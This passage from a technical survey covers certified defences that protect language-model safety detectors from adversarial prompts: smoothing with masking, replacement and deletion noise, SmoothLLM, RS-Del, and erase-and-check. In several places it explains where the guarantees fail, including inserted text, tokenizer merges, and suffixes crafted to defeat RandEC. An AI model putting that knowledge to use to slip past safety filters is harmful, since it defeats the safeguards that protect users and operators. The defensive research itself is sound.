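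Cohen and colleagues used an argument of this kind for Gaussian noise, improving on weaker guarantees that relied on differential privacy and information theory. Lee and colleagues extended the argument to other kinds of noise, including noise on discrete data such as text. They divide the randomized inputs into regions with a constant likelihood ratio and fill the regions in order of that ratio, using a fraction of the last one. Their main discrete example, which replaces each entry with a random other value, is the same as replacement noise. *Efficient Robustness Certificates for Discrete Data* (Bojchevski, Gasteiger and Günnemann, 2020) develops a certificate whose computation time does not depend on the length of the input or the number of possible values, because only the positions where the two inputs differ affect the likelihood ratio.

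The bound predates the work of Chen and colleagues, who describe their likelihood-ratio construction as established. They apply it to safety detectors for language models, present it as a knapsack problem, and add a version for yes-or-no functions, the 0-1 method. They also derive and compare explicit formulas for masking and replacement noise. This comparison and the certificates for real detectors are probably the most useful parts, since their experiments do not use the 0-1 method.

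### Using several reference prompts

The bound is already the best possible given only the clean score, so a stronger certificate needs more information. Some can come from the structure of the model, which Lee and colleagues use to obtain better guarantees for decision trees. Little is known about the structure of a large language model that would help in the same way, but the defender can always get more information by running the model on more prompts.

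Chen and colleagues propose measuring the average score on several reference prompts x₁, x₂ and so on, and requiring the worst function to match all the scores. Suppose that in the three-text example a second reference prompt produces A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6, and that its measured score is also 0.9. The old worst function would score only 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.3 = 0.7 on this prompt, so it cannot be the real f. The worst function that matches both scores has f′(A) = 1, f′(B) = 0.71 and f′(C) = 0.93. Its score under attack is 0.87, up from 0.70 with one reference prompt.

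There are now two knapsacks to fill with the same items, and a text that takes up little room in one may take up a lot in the other, so this is no longer a knapsack problem. The fractional version becomes a linear program, and the yes-or-no version becomes an integer linear program. Standard software can solve small linear programs, but for real prompts someone would first have to find a way to group the texts. Chen and colleagues leave this to future work and report no results.

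Two attacks that change the same number of tokens in x may be at different distances from x₂, so the symmetry that reduced all attacks to one calculation is partly lost. The measured scores are also only estimates, so each constraint should require the score to be at least the lower confidence limit, and the risk of error has to be divided among all the reference prompts.

A reference prompt helps only if the noise often turns it and the attacked prompt into the same texts. If the two prompts are identical, measuring the score tests only that one attack. The proposal would be worthwhile if a manageable number of reference prompts could rule out bad behaviour on far more attacks, but nobody has yet shown this for text.

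## Bounds for masked and replaced tokens

For masking and replacement noise, the knapsack calculation reduces to formulas short enough to work out by hand. If the attacker changes d tokens and keeps the prompt the same length, the likelihood ratio depends only on those d positions, because the noise treats each token independently and the unchanged positions cancel.

### Masking

Any text z that masking noise can produce from the clean prompt has a likelihood ratio of either 0 or 1. If z still shows the original token at any of the d changed positions, the ratio is 0, because the attacked prompt has a different token there and cannot produce z. If the noise has masked all d changed positions, the ratio is 1, because both prompts produce z with the same probability. The noise masks all d positions with probability β^d, so the texts with ratio 1 have a total probability of β^d under the clean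 prompt, and the texts with ratio 0 have the remaining 1 − β^d.

The worst function fills the knapsack with the ratio-0 texts, which add nothing to the attacked score. If p_A is at most 1 − β^d, these texts are enough and the bound is 0. Otherwise the rest must come from texts with ratio 1, which add as much to the attacked score as to the clean one. Therefore

p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − β^d).

A certificate for d changes requires this to be at least τ, which means β^d ≥ 1 − p_A + τ. Taking logarithms gives the formula that Chen and colleagues derive (the inequality flips because ln β is negative):

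certified radius = ⌊ ln(1 − p_A + τ) / ln β ⌋.

With β = 0.25, p_A = 0.99 and a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, β^d must be at least 0.010046. It is 0.0156 for three changes and 0.0039 for four, so the radius is 3. The formula gives the same radius, with a quotient of 3.32 before rounding. The guarantee at three changes is weak, because the bound is only 0.99 − 0.9844 = 0.0056, which means the detector might flag only about one randomized copy in 178.

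Even with a perfect clean score (p_A = 1), the bound after d changes is only β^d. For β = 0.1, that is 0.1 after one change and 0.01 after two, so a threshold of 0.5 cannot certify robustness to even one change, however good the detector is. With a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵, the largest possible radius is 4 for β = 0.1 and 7 for β = 0.25.

More masking raises these ceilings but usually lowers p_A. For the detector that looks only for "lock", the two effects cancel. Its clean score on "pick lock" is 1 − β, so the bound for one change is 0 at every noise level.

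### Masking a fixed number of positions

RanMASK masks a fixed share of the words in each copy instead of deciding separately for each word. The bound for this kind of noise comes from work on images. Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, keep k of an image's m pixels, chosen uniformly at random, and replace the others with a symbol for "no information". The attacker changes d pixels. Of the C(m, k) equally likely selections, C(m − d, k) avoid all the changed pixels, so a copy shows at least one of them with probability

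Δ = 1 − C(m − d, k) / C(m, k).

Both images are equally likely to produce any given copy that shows no changed pixel, so the score can fall by at most Δ, and p_adv ≥ p_A − Δ. The likelihood ratio again takes only the values 0 and 1, and 1 − Δ replaces β^d.

For a text of 20 words with 12 masked, 1 − Δ is 12/20 = 0.6 for one changed word and (12/20) · (11/19) = 0.347 for two. Independent masking at β = 0.6 gives 0.6 and 0.36. Masking a fixed number of words gives a slightly lower value for two changed words because masking one leaves fewer masks for the other. Its bound drops to 0 if the attacker changes more than 12 words. The difference between the two methods disappears in long texts. At a threshold of 1/2, masking 12 of the 20 words certifies robustness to one changed word if p_A is at least 0.9, but can never certify robustness to two.

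Levine and Feizi tested their classifier on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. When it kept only 45 pixels, it classified 96.7% of the digits correctly. The certificate for the median image covered any change to 8 pixels, which requires a clean score of about 0.88. The attack they tried needed 31 pixels on the median image, so the true figure is between 8 and 31. Keeping 100 pixels raised accuracy to 98.8% but halved the median certificate to 4 pixels.

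Zeng and colleagues try to subtract less than Δ. A copy that shows a changed word can lower the score only if the classifier was right about the corresponding copy of the clean text, so they multiply Δ by the probability that it was. This would be valid if the defender knew that probability for the positions the attacker picks. *MaskPure* follows Zeng and colleagues in approximating it by the clean score, so the result is no longer a worst-case bound. Suppose the noise masks exactly one word of "pick lock" and the detector flags only texts that contain "lock". The clean score is 1/2 and Δ for one change is 1/2. The approximation gives a lower bound of 1/2 − 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 after any single substitution, but replacing "lock" with a synonym lowers the score to 0.

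A sounder improvement on counting comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, which Jia and colleagues later used to obtain a tighter certificate for the same noise, according to *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024). When f can take any value between 0 and 1, p_A alone gives no stronger bound, so the improvement must use more information, such as the scores of the other classes or the fact that the classifier gives a yes-or-no answer. Masking certificates have also spread beyond classification. *RobustMask* (2025) uses random masking to protect models that rank documents in search results.

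### Replacing words with synonyms

An attacker who may only use synonyms is much easier to defend against. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) gives every word a list of possible replacements, including the word itself, and replaces each word with one chosen uniformly at random from its list. Synonyms have lists of the same length.

If the attacker changes a word to a synonym, the two lists usually overlap. A replacement on both lists is equally likely from either word, which gives a ratio of 1. A replacement that is only on the original word's list gives a ratio of 0. So this is the masking argument again, but with the share of common entries in place of β. Let q be the smallest share that a word has in common with any of its synonyms. For an attacker who may change R words, multiply the R smallest values of q in the text:

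p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − q₁ · q₂ · … · q_R).

If each changed word's list of 100 possible replacements shares at least 90 entries with the list of every synonym, five changes lower the score by at most 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. With masking, an overlap of 0.9 would require masking 90% of the text.

Ye and colleagues let the attacker change every word of a film review at once. Most of the factors must be much closer to 1 than 0.9, since a product of 200 factors of 0.9 would be too close to zero to give a useful bound. They build the lists from clusters of words connected by chains of synonyms. Every word in a cluster of fewer than K words gets the whole cluster as its list, so q is exactly 1 and changing one of these words into another does not weaken the bound. Only words in larger clusters, whose lists contain the K nearest words, can have different lists.

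On IMDB reviews with a small neural network, K = 20 gave 88.5% accuracy but only 65.6% certified accuracy, because the lists overlapped too little. K = 100 gave 88.1% and 81.2%. K = 1,000 gave 67.5% and 65.1%, a small gap, but the noise had badly damaged many of the reviews. With the language model BERT, certified accuracy reached 87.35%. A word-swapping attack had reduced the accuracy of an undefended BERT from 91% to 20.1%.

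The guarantee covers only substitutions in the synonym table, not a suffix of random tokens or a synonym missing from the table. Chen and colleagues note that the lists can't include the whole vocabulary, because the noise would then destroy the meaning of the text. *Text-CRS* (2023) criticises equal replacement probabilities, since some synonyms are closer than others, and uses probabilities that depend on similarity. The likelihood ratio can then take values other than 0 and 1, so this simple formula no longer applies.

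### Replacing tokens with any other token

Replacement noise keeps a token with probability 1 − β and changes it to each of the other |V| − 1 tokens with probability α = β/(|V| − 1). Any prompt can now turn into any text of the same length, so no text has a ratio of exactly 0.

At each of the d changed positions, the randomized text has the original token, the attacker's token, or some other token. Let i be the number of these positions where z differs from the clean prompt, and j the number where it differs from the attacked prompt. Then d − i positions have the original token, d − j have the attacker's token, and i + j − d have another one. At these positions, the clean prompt produces z with probability α^i (1 − β)^(d − i), and the attacked prompt does so with probability α^j (1 − β)^(d − j). The likelihood ratio is therefore

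r = (α / (1 − β))^(j − i).

All texts with the same i and j can share one item in the knapsack. To count them, choose the i positions that lose the original token, choose which d − j of those get the attacker's token, and give each remaining one any of the |V| − 2 other tokens. Multiplying this count by the clean probability of each text gives the weight of the group:

v(i, j) = C(d, i) · C(i, d − j) · (|V| − 2)^(i + j − d) · α^i · (1 − β)^(d − i).

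For ten changed tokens, this leaves 66 groups to sort instead of about 10⁴⁷ texts.

With d = 1 there are only three groups. The table shows them for β = 0.1 and an alphabet of 100 characters, where α = 0.1/99, or about 0.00101.

| At the changed position | i, j | Clean probability | Attacked probability | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original character | 0, 1 | 0.9 | 0.00101 | 0.0011 |
| Some other character | 1, 1 | 0.09899 | 0.09899 | 1 |
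| Attacker's character | 1, 0 | 0.00101 | 0.9 | 891 |

Filling the knapsack from the top of the table gives three formulas, depending on how full it gets:

- If p_A is at most 1 − β, p_adv = p_A · α / (1 − β).
- If p_A is between 1 − β and 1 − α, p_adv = p_A − (1 − β) + α.
- If p_A is at least 1 − α, p_adv = 1 − (1 − p_A)(1 − β) / α.

The middle formula is the masking bound plus α. The last one rises steeply, from 0.1 at p_A = 0.99899 to 1 at p_A = 1. A clean score of exactly 1 guarantees a score of 1 on every attacked prompt of the same length, for any number of changes, because f must then return 1 for every possible text. Under masking, f could still return 0 for texts that show one of the attacker's tokens, because masking the clean prompt never produces those texts.

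### The size of the vocabulary

A threshold of 0.5 falls in the steep part. Setting the last formula equal to 0.5 gives

1 − p_A = 0.5 · α / (1 − β).

For 100 characters and β = 0.1, the right-hand side is 0.00056, so p_A must be at least 0.99944. For 50,257 tokens, α is 0.00000199, and p_A must be at least 0.9999989. A million copies are too few to establish this at 99% confidence, because even if the detector flags every copy, the lower limit on p_A is 0.9999954. Establishing it would take about 4.2 million copies, all of them flagged.

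The next table compares the clean scores needed to certify one change at β = 0.1. The last column gives the number of copies needed at a threshold of 0.5 if the detector flags every copy.

| Noise | Clean score for τ = 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ | Clean score for τ = 0.5 | Copies for τ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 0.900046 | impossible | none suffice |
| Replacement, 50,257 tokens | 0.900044 | 0.9999989 | 4.2 million |
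| Replacement, 100 characters | 0.041 | 0.99944 | 8,200 |

The value of 0.041 is correct, although it looks like a mistake. When the attacker has changed one character, the noise restores the original by chance in about one copy in 990. That rate is 22 times the threshold, so a detector that flags only 4% of the copies of the clean prompt still gets a certificate for one changed character. With a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, the noise restores the original in about two copies in a million, which is too rare to help.

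Even with a small alphabet, large radii are hard to certify at a threshold of one half. For two changed characters, the clean score must be above 0.9999993, because the highest-ratio group has a clean probability of only α². Establishing that score would take more than seven million copies, all classified correctly.

As the vocabulary grows, α shrinks towards 0, so the noise almost never turns an original token into the attacker's token or the reverse. The ratio is then near 0 for a text that keeps an original token, and 1 for a text in which the noise has turned all d tokens into unrelated ones. These are the two levels of the masking bound, and the replacement bound approaches that bound for any fixed clean score below 1. At a clean score of exactly 1, replacement guarantees 1 and masking guarantees β^d for every vocabulary size, so the bounds do not converge.

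### Why replacement is never weaker at the same clean score

Chen and colleagues prove that replacement noise gives at least as large a certified radius as masking when p_A, τ and β are the same. To prove this, they show how to turn masked text into text with replacement noise without knowing the original prompt.

Two steps turn masking noise into exactly replacement noise. The first fills each blank with a token drawn uniformly from the whole vocabulary. The second redraws each token that was visible in the same way, with probability α/(1 − β). The total probability of a random draw at a given position is then β + α, so any particular wrong token appears with probability (β + α)/|V|, which equals α because β = (|V| − 1)α. The original token appears with the remaining probability, 1 − β.

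If f is the worst function for replacement noise, we can define a function on masked text by applying this conversion, then f, and averaging the results. The new function also takes values between 0 and 1, and it has the same clean and attacked scores as f. The minimum attacked score under masking therefore cannot be higher than the minimum under replacement noise.

Informally, replacing tokens at random instead of masking them hides which positions the noise affected, and hiding this can never make the clean and attacked prompts easier to tell apart.

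The conversion works only if α/(1 − β) is a valid probability, so β must be at most 1 − 1/|V|. For a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this excludes only noise levels above 0.99998. A similar conversion from a larger vocabulary to a smaller one shows that the bound cannot rise as the vocabulary grows, provided β is at most 1 − 1/|V| for the smaller vocabulary. With more noise than that, a token is less likely to stay the same than to become any particular other token, and the bound can rise with vocabulary size. For example, with β = 0.9, p_A = 0.5 and one change, the bound is 0.15 for a vocabulary of three tokens and 0.30 for a vocabulary of four.

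For real tokenizers, the advantage of replacement is tiny. Chen and colleagues calculated both radii for 12 combinations of β and clean score with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and the radii differed for only one combination. At β = 0.25 and a clean score of 0.93754, replacement certifies two changes and masking certifies one. The bounds for two changes are about 0.000050 for replacement and 0.000040 for masking, and the threshold of 0.000046 lies between them. This happens only within a range of clean scores about 0.00001 wide.

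### Why masking can still do better

The theorem compares masking and replacement at the same clean score, but a real detector rarely scores the same under both. The blanks left by masking weaken the bound, but they also help the detector recover what the prompt said. With one change and β = 0.1, replacement adds only α to the masking bound. If replacement makes the detector miss even three more copies in a million than masking does, masking gives the higher bound.

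Levine and Feizi calculated how much the blanks help with images of ImageNet size, which have 150,528 colour values. They compared their method with the replacement noise of Lee and colleagues at settings where both need a clean score of 0.596 to certify one changed value. At these settings, both methods keep about a tenth of the values, though Levine and Feizi's keeps slightly fewer. If all images are equally likely, an image with blanks contains about 116,000 bits of information about the original, while one with random replacements contains only about 51,000.

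The published certificates for images differ even more. The median radius was 8 pixels with blanks and 4 with replacement on MNIST, and 16 with blanks and 1 with replacement on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures are not directly comparable, because Lee and colleagues counted each colour channel of a pixel separately, but correcting for this would widen the gap. Levine and Feizi also tried marking removed pixels with the average grey instead of a special symbol, which reduced the median radius on MNIST only from 8 to 7. Few real pixels are exactly that grey, so the classifier can still detect which ones are missing.

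The same difference affects models that repair text, as GPT-4o's trouble with unmarked replacements showed. Chen and colleagues measured the average radius for substitutions anywhere in the prompt. Of the four detectors they tested, two had a larger radius with masking and two had a larger radius with replacement. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the clean scores differed.

### Character noise in SmoothLLM

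Chen and colleagues also publish certificates for SmoothLLM. They model it as replacement noise that changes each character independently with probability β, so the formulas above hold with the alphabet in place of the vocabulary. The resulting radius is measured in characters. Changing "lock" to "safe" changes four characters but only one token, if each word is a single token.

The swap version of the original SmoothLLM instead picks exactly M positions in each copy, which matters a lot for the bound. For a prompt of 100 characters with M = 10, every copy of the clean prompt differs from it in at most ten places. Suppose the attacker changes one character. With probability 0.9 all ten swaps miss that character, and with probability 0.99¹⁰ = 0.904 every swap draws a character that differs from the one already there. When both happen, which has probability 0.9 · 0.904 = 0.814, the copy differs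 from the clean prompt in eleven places. The clean prompt could not have produced this copy, so the worst function gives it a score of 0. Even a clean score of 1 therefore guarantees a score of only 0.186 after one changed character.

Under independent replacement, the same clean score would guarantee a score of 1 for any number of changed characters, because that noise can change any number of characters. The certificates for independent noise therefore cannot be applied directly to the original algorithm. A real chat model may do far better than 0.186, but showing this would require more than its clean score.

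SmoothLLM also takes a majority vote, which would almost always fail if the average score were near the detector threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵. The published certificate therefore does not establish whether the original defence's vote succeeds. A useful guarantee for the vote would have to show that the share of safe replies is above one half. With independent replacement at β = 0.1 and 100 characters, this requires a clean score above 0.99944 for a single changed character.

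The other two versions of SmoothLLM, which use patches and insertions, need separate calculations. Patches change a block of neighbouring characters together, so the positions are not independent and do not cancel one by one. Insertions lengthen the prompt and shift every later character, so the prompts cannot be compared position by position.

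## Random deletion and bounds for inserted or deleted text

The position-by-position bounds for masking and replacement noise fail if an attacker puts "please" in front of "tell me how to pick a lock". Masking turns the original prompt into seven-token texts and the attacked prompt into eight-token texts, so the two prompts have no randomized texts in common and the lower bound is 0.

Padding does not help much. Adding a filler token to the end of the original gives both prompts eight tokens, but the shift makes all eight positions differ. At β = 0.25, even a perfect clean score guarantees only 0.25⁸ under attack, about 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, which is below the detector threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ that Chen and colleagues use. They state that their guarantees do not cover insertions or deletions.

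Deleting tokens instead of masking them solves the problem because a deletion leaves no gap. If the noise deletes "please", the remaining seven words are the original prompt.

### From shared subsequences to a certificate

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of noise for classifiers that read sequences, such as the bytes of a program. The noise deletes each element independently with a fixed probability p_del and joins up the rest, leaving no mark where anything is missing. Deleting "how" from the example, for instance, leaves "tell me to pick a lock", which is fluent but means something else. As with RanMASK, they train the classifier on randomized inputs.

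The noise only deletes text, but the guarantee also covers insertions and substitutions. Huang and colleagues call it a misconception that the noise has to use the same kinds of edits as the attacker. The guarantee holds as long as random deletion often turns two prompts a few edits apart into the same texts.

An inserted token is the simplest case. The noise deletes "please" with probability p_del, and it treats the other seven tokens exactly as it would in the original prompt. The average score over the copies without "please" is therefore the clean score p_A. The copies that keep "please" could all score 0, so

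g(x_adv) ≥ p_del · p_A.

If the attacker deletes "tell" instead, the argument runs the other way. Whenever the noise deletes "tell" from the original, the result is a noisy version of the attacked prompt. The copies that keep "tell" can contribute at most 1 − p_del to the clean score, and the rest of it must come from the attacked prompt's texts:

g(x_adv) ≥ 1 − (1 − p_A) / p_del.

Changing "lock" to "safe" combines a deletion and an insertion. Both prompts contain "tell me how to pick a", and random deletion turns each into a noisy version of these six words with probability p_del. These noisy versions contribute at least p_A − (1 − p_del) to the clean prompt's score. The attacked prompt produces them equally often, so its score is also at least p_A − (1 − p_del).

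For several edits, Huang and colleagues use the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of tokens that occurs in both sequences in the same order, possibly with other tokens in between. Let the clean prompt have n tokens, the attacked one m tokens, and the shared subsequence L tokens. Then

g(x_adv) ≥ p_del^(m − n) · (p_A − 1 + p_del^(n − L)).

The last step is to find the worst mix of r edits. Substitutions lower the bound most, because each one removes a shared token and also adds a foreign one. For any r insertions, deletions and substitutions together,

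p_adv ≥ p_A − (1 − p_del^r),

and the certified radius is

⌊ ln(1 − p_A + τ) / ln p_del ⌋.

This is the masking formula with p_del in place of β, but the radius is now measured in edit distance. The bound is better if the attacker can only insert or only delete text. The table gives the results for p_del = 0.9, a clean score of 0.95 and a threshold of 1/2.

| Attacker's edits | Lower bound after r edits | Bound after 5 edits | Certified radius |
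|---|---|---|---|
| Insertions only | p_del^r · p_A | 0.561 | 6 |
| Deletions only | 1 − (1 − p_A) / p_del^r | 0.915 | 21 |
| Any mix | p_A − (1 − p_del^r) | 0.540 | 5 |

The insertion bound never reaches 0, which matters when the threshold is tiny. With p_del = 0.61 and a clean score of 0.99, a threshold of 4.6 × 10⁻⁵ allows 20 inserted tokens anywhere in the prompt, but only nine edits of any kind. If the clean score is 0.5, the limits are 18 insertions and one edit of any kind. A mediocre detector could therefore have a useful certificate against insertions, provided the threshold does not cause too many false alarms. Chen and colleagues calibrated their threshold for other kinds of noise, so a detector run on texts with most of their words missing would need its own threshold.

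Huang and colleagues consider the likelihood-ratio method unworkable here because the set of edited sequences has a complicated geometry. Repeated tokens, for example, let the same text arise from a prompt in several ways. They describe their bound as loose, but it is exact for a prompt whose tokens are all different. If the attacker replaces r of those tokens with one that occurs nowhere in the prompt, the likelihood ratios are 0 and 1, as with masking, and filling the knapsack gives the same formula. For a file with many repeated bytes, the true minimum may well be higher than the bound.

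The formula they print for an attacker who may insert and delete but not substitute needs a correction at low thresholds. It uses only the insertion bound, which is right for thresholds of at least 1/2, but below that deletions can do more damage than insertions. Suppose the noise deletes 90% of tokens, the threshold is 0.2, and the detector flags any text containing at least one of eight particular words, each of which occurs once in the prompt. The clean score is 1 − 0.9⁸ = 0.57, and the printed formula gives a radius of 9. But an attacker can lower the score to 0 by deleting the eight words, which takes only eight edits. The formula for attackers who may use any mix of edits does not have this problem.

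### Malware detection

Huang and colleagues tested RS-Del on Windows programs. Edit distance suits this setting because malware authors can add, remove or overwrite bytes to get past a detector. The base classifier was MalConv, a neural network that reads a program's raw bytes. The table gives the results on Sleipnir2, one of two collections of harmful and harmless programs. The last column gives the largest radius possible in a majority vote, calculated from the radius formula with a perfect clean score.

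| Bytes deleted | Accuracy | Median certified radius | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | none | none |
| 90% | 97.1% | 6 | 6 |
| 95% | 97.8% | 13 | 13 |
| 97% | 97.4% | 22 | 22 |
| 99% | 98.1% | 68 | 68 |
| 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 | 138 |
| 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 | 692 |

The median radius is at or just below the maximum in every row. For at least half the programs, the classifier gives the same answer on almost every copy, so only the deletion rate limits the radius. At a deletion rate of 99.5%, the system classified 91% of the programs correctly with a certificate for at least 128 byte edits. Certification took on the order of a thousand model runs per program, while checking every possible edit would have taken more than 10³⁰⁸.

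To show what an attacker can do by changing 128 bytes, Huang and colleagues ran a widely used set of hand-written detection rules on the programs in their second collection, VTFeed. Fewer than 128 bytes triggered 83% of the matches, so an attacker could avoid most of these rules with a change of that size. But 137 bytes are only about 0.06% of a typical file in Sleipnir2. RS-Del also reduced accuracy more on VTFeed, from 98.9% to 92.1% at 97% deletion and to 86.9% at 99%.

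Lowering the threshold for the malicious class raised the median radius for malware to as much as 582 bytes at 99.5% deletion, with the same accuracy. By the radius formula, a radius that large requires a threshold of about 0.054 or less. A harmless program then needs a score of about 0.946 to pass, which limits its certified radius to 11 bytes. Huang and colleagues accept this because attackers have little reason to make harmless programs look malicious.

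They also compared RS-Del with Levine and Feizi's masking method, adapted to bytes. At equal noise levels, RS-Del had higher certified accuracy at every radius, even though its certificates also cover insertions and deletions. This is a little surprising, because dropping the blanks from masked text turns it into text with deletions, so a detector for masked files has at least as much information. RS-Del probably did better because its network learned its task better.

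In tests with six published attacks, RS-Del had the lowest attack success rate against four on both collections. It lowered the success rate of one attack that had no known defence by 20 percentage points. Four of the six attacks made far more edits than the certificates cover, so these results have the usual weaknesses of ordinary attack tests.

Programs tolerate this much deletion because they are long. A file of 250,000 bytes has about 1,250 left after 99.5% deletion, while a 15-token request would lose every token in 93% of copies. The radii for malware are therefore weak evidence of what is possible for short prompts.

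### Adapting the deletion rate

No single deletion rate suits both short and long inputs, and most text collections contain both. At a deletion rate of 90%, a ten-word sentence loses every word in 35% of its copies, while a 500-word article keeps about 50 words, often enough to identify its topic. At 50%, the sentence may still be intelligible, but the largest possible radius in a majority vote is 1 for both texts, when the article could have had a radius of 6 at the 90% rate with little loss of accuracy.

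*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) lets the deletion rate depend on the input. The basic method sets the rate by input length. A second version, AdaptDel+, groups inputs into bins and tunes the rates on data.

The RS-Del proof does not cover adaptive deletion rates, because an attacker who inserts or deletes tokens also changes the rate. Suppose the rate is 0.50 for a ten-token prompt and 0.52 for an eleven-token prompt, and the attacker inserts one token that does not occur in the original ten. At a fixed rate of 0.50, every text without the inserted token would be exactly half as likely to result from the attacked prompt as from the clean one. With the adaptive rate, this ratio is 0.35 for the text with all ten original tokens and 0.77 for the empty text. The higher rate makes the inserted token more likely to be deleted, but it also tends to remove more of the original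 request.

The ratio depends only on how many shared tokens survive, so Huang and colleagues can group the texts by that number and solve a knapsack problem. The worst function fills the knapsack with the longest texts first if the attacked prompt has the higher rate, as here, and with the shortest first if it has the lower rate. For a clean score of 0.95, the bound in the example is just under 0.49, compared with 0.475 at a fixed rate of 0.50. The method leaves out texts that contain unshared tokens and rounds down when it splits a group, so the bound is valid but not always the best possible.

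For an arbitrary rule, they would have to calculate this bound for every attacked prompt within the budget. When the rate depends only on length, the bound depends only on the clean score, the two lengths and the number of shared tokens. They can then calculate it once for each combination of insertion, deletion and substitution counts, and ten edits allow only 66 combinations.

Huang and colleagues evaluated both versions on four language tasks with inputs of different lengths. They report stronger robustness than earlier methods on all four, with little or no loss of ordinary accuracy. In the best case, the median certificate covered 10³⁰ times as many texts as before. For a text of 200 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,257, that increase corresponds to only four or five more edits, roughly, because there are about 20 million ways to make one insertion or substitution, and each further edit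 multiplies the number of covered texts by several million.

### Erase-and-check

If an attacker can only insert tokens, the prompt still contains the original request, and a defender can look for it directly. Erase-and-check, from *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, does this in three modes. It flags a prompt if its filter flags any partly erased version.

The suffix mode erases the last token, then the last two, and so on up to a limit d. For "tell me how to pick a lock }} oak describing == tuple", the version with five tokens erased is the original request. The insertion mode erases each block of up to d neighbouring tokens in turn, in case the attacker put the extra text in the middle. The infusion mode does the same for each set of up to d tokens, adjacent or not. When the paper came out, its authors knew of no attack that needed the infusion mode. They included it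 to show that the method could handle new threats.

| Mode | Erased text | Versions of a 36-token prompt for d = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Suffix | The last tokens | 20 |
| Insertion | One block anywhere | 530 |
| Infusion | Any set of tokens | about 55 billion |

If the attacker inserted at most d tokens in the way that the mode allows, one of the erased versions is the original prompt. The share of harmful prompts detected under any such attack is therefore at least the filter's detection rate on the original prompts, which a defender can measure without running an attack. With Llama 2 as the filter, this guaranteed rate is 92% on the 520 harmful prompts of AdvBench. With DistilBERT, a much smaller language model trained for the task, it is 100% on 120 AdvBench prompts kept out of training. Both rates hold in all three modes and for every value of d.

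The guarantee also holds for filters that make random choices, such as Llama 2. For these filters, the probability of detection under attack is at least the probability that the filter flags the original prompt. If the filter never flags the original, there is no guarantee for that prompt. DistilBERT detected all 120 prompts, but at 95% confidence its true detection rate on similar prompts could be as low as 97.5%. Prompts from other sources could be harder to detect.

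The guarantee doesn't cover substitutions or deletions. If the attacker changes "lock" to "safe", erasing tokens cannot bring "lock" back. Because the attacker submits text, the tokenizer might also merge the end of the request with the start of the suffix. If "lock" followed by "smith" became the single token "locksmith", no erased version would contain the original request. The theorem excludes this case by defining the attack as a sequence of added tokens.

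### What the guarantee costs

The detection guarantee does not weaken as d grows, unlike every bound from random noise, but false alarms and computing time increase. Each erased version of a harmless prompt is another text that the filter could wrongly flag. If the filter wrongly flagged each version independently with probability 0.1%, it would flag about 2% of harmless 36-token prompts in the suffix mode and 41% in the insertion mode at d = 20. In practice, the errors are not independent, because the versions are so similar.

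The authors reduced false alarms by training DistilBERT on erased versions of safe prompts, labelled as safe. They did not train it on erased versions of harmful prompts, because these are not necessarily harmful. In the suffix mode at d = 20, erase-and-check classified 97% of safe prompts correctly with Llama 2 and 98% with DistilBERT. The next table gives the results for DistilBERT in the other two modes on 120 safe prompts.

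| Mode | Most tokens erased | Safe prompts classified correctly | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 10 | 98.3% | 0.28 |
| Insertion | 20 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Insertion | 30 | 98.3% | 0.30 |
| Infusion | 2 | 100% | 0.32 |
| Infusion | 4 | 100% | 4.59 |
| Infusion | 6 | 99.2% | 28.11 |

Llama 2 was up to 40 times slower in the insertion mode, and its accuracy on safe prompts fell faster. The authors therefore erased at most 12 tokens in that mode and at most three in the infusion mode.

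The times for the insertion mode hardly change between 10 and 30 erased tokens because the safe prompts averaged only about 14 tokens. A 14-token prompt has 105 possible blocks, and raising the limit above 14 adds none. A 1,000-token prompt has 19,810 blocks of up to 20 tokens, about 190 times as many. Long conversations and documents would therefore take much longer to check than these tests suggest.

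The safe prompts were also easy. ChatGPT wrote them, and the published examples ask about topics like solar energy, Halloween traditions and the life of Marie Curie. The false alarm rates might be much higher for harmless questions about poisons, weapons or computer security.

### Faster versions without the full guarantee

*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* also describes three variants that need less computation. One of them, RandEC, always checks the complete prompt but only a random sample of the erased versions. When GCG optimized 20-token suffixes against the DistilBERT filter, the filter alone detected none of the attacked prompts, while RandEC detected more than 90% of them by checking 30% of the erased versions. This took less than 0.03 seconds per prompt.

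The paper gives RandEC no guarantee because the sample can miss the original request, but the sampling rate implies a weak one. If RandEC checks six of the 20 erased versions, it has a 30% chance of including the original, so it flags the attacked prompt at least that often whenever the filter flags the original. The much higher detection rate in the test shows that the filter usually flagged other versions too, such as the request with only part of the suffix. A stronger attacker could look for a suffix that hides the request from the filter as long as any of it remains. Detection could then fall to 30% per attempt, and the attacker would get past the filter within a few tries.

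The other two versions use the filter to choose which tokens to erase, rather than choosing at random. GreedyEC repeatedly erases the token whose removal most increases the filter's score for harm. After nine rounds, it detected over 94% of the attacked prompts and wrongly flagged fewer than 4% of safe ones. GradEC uses the filter's gradients and detected 76% of the attacked prompts after 100 steps. The attack targeted the filter alone, so the tests do not show how either defence would do against an attacker who optimizes through the erasing step.

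### Smoothing with a threshold close to zero

Erase-and-check gets its strong guarantee by flagging a prompt if the filter flags any version of it. The paper compares this with a majority vote over the same versions in the suffix mode. An attacker who appends ℓ tokens creates ℓ versions that were not among those of the original prompt, and in the worst case the filter classifies all of them as safe. The vote therefore cannot certify a suffix of more than d/2 tokens. If the filter flags only s versions of the original, the vote also cannot certify more than s − 1 tokens, and s may be small because a request often stops being harmful once it loses its last few words.

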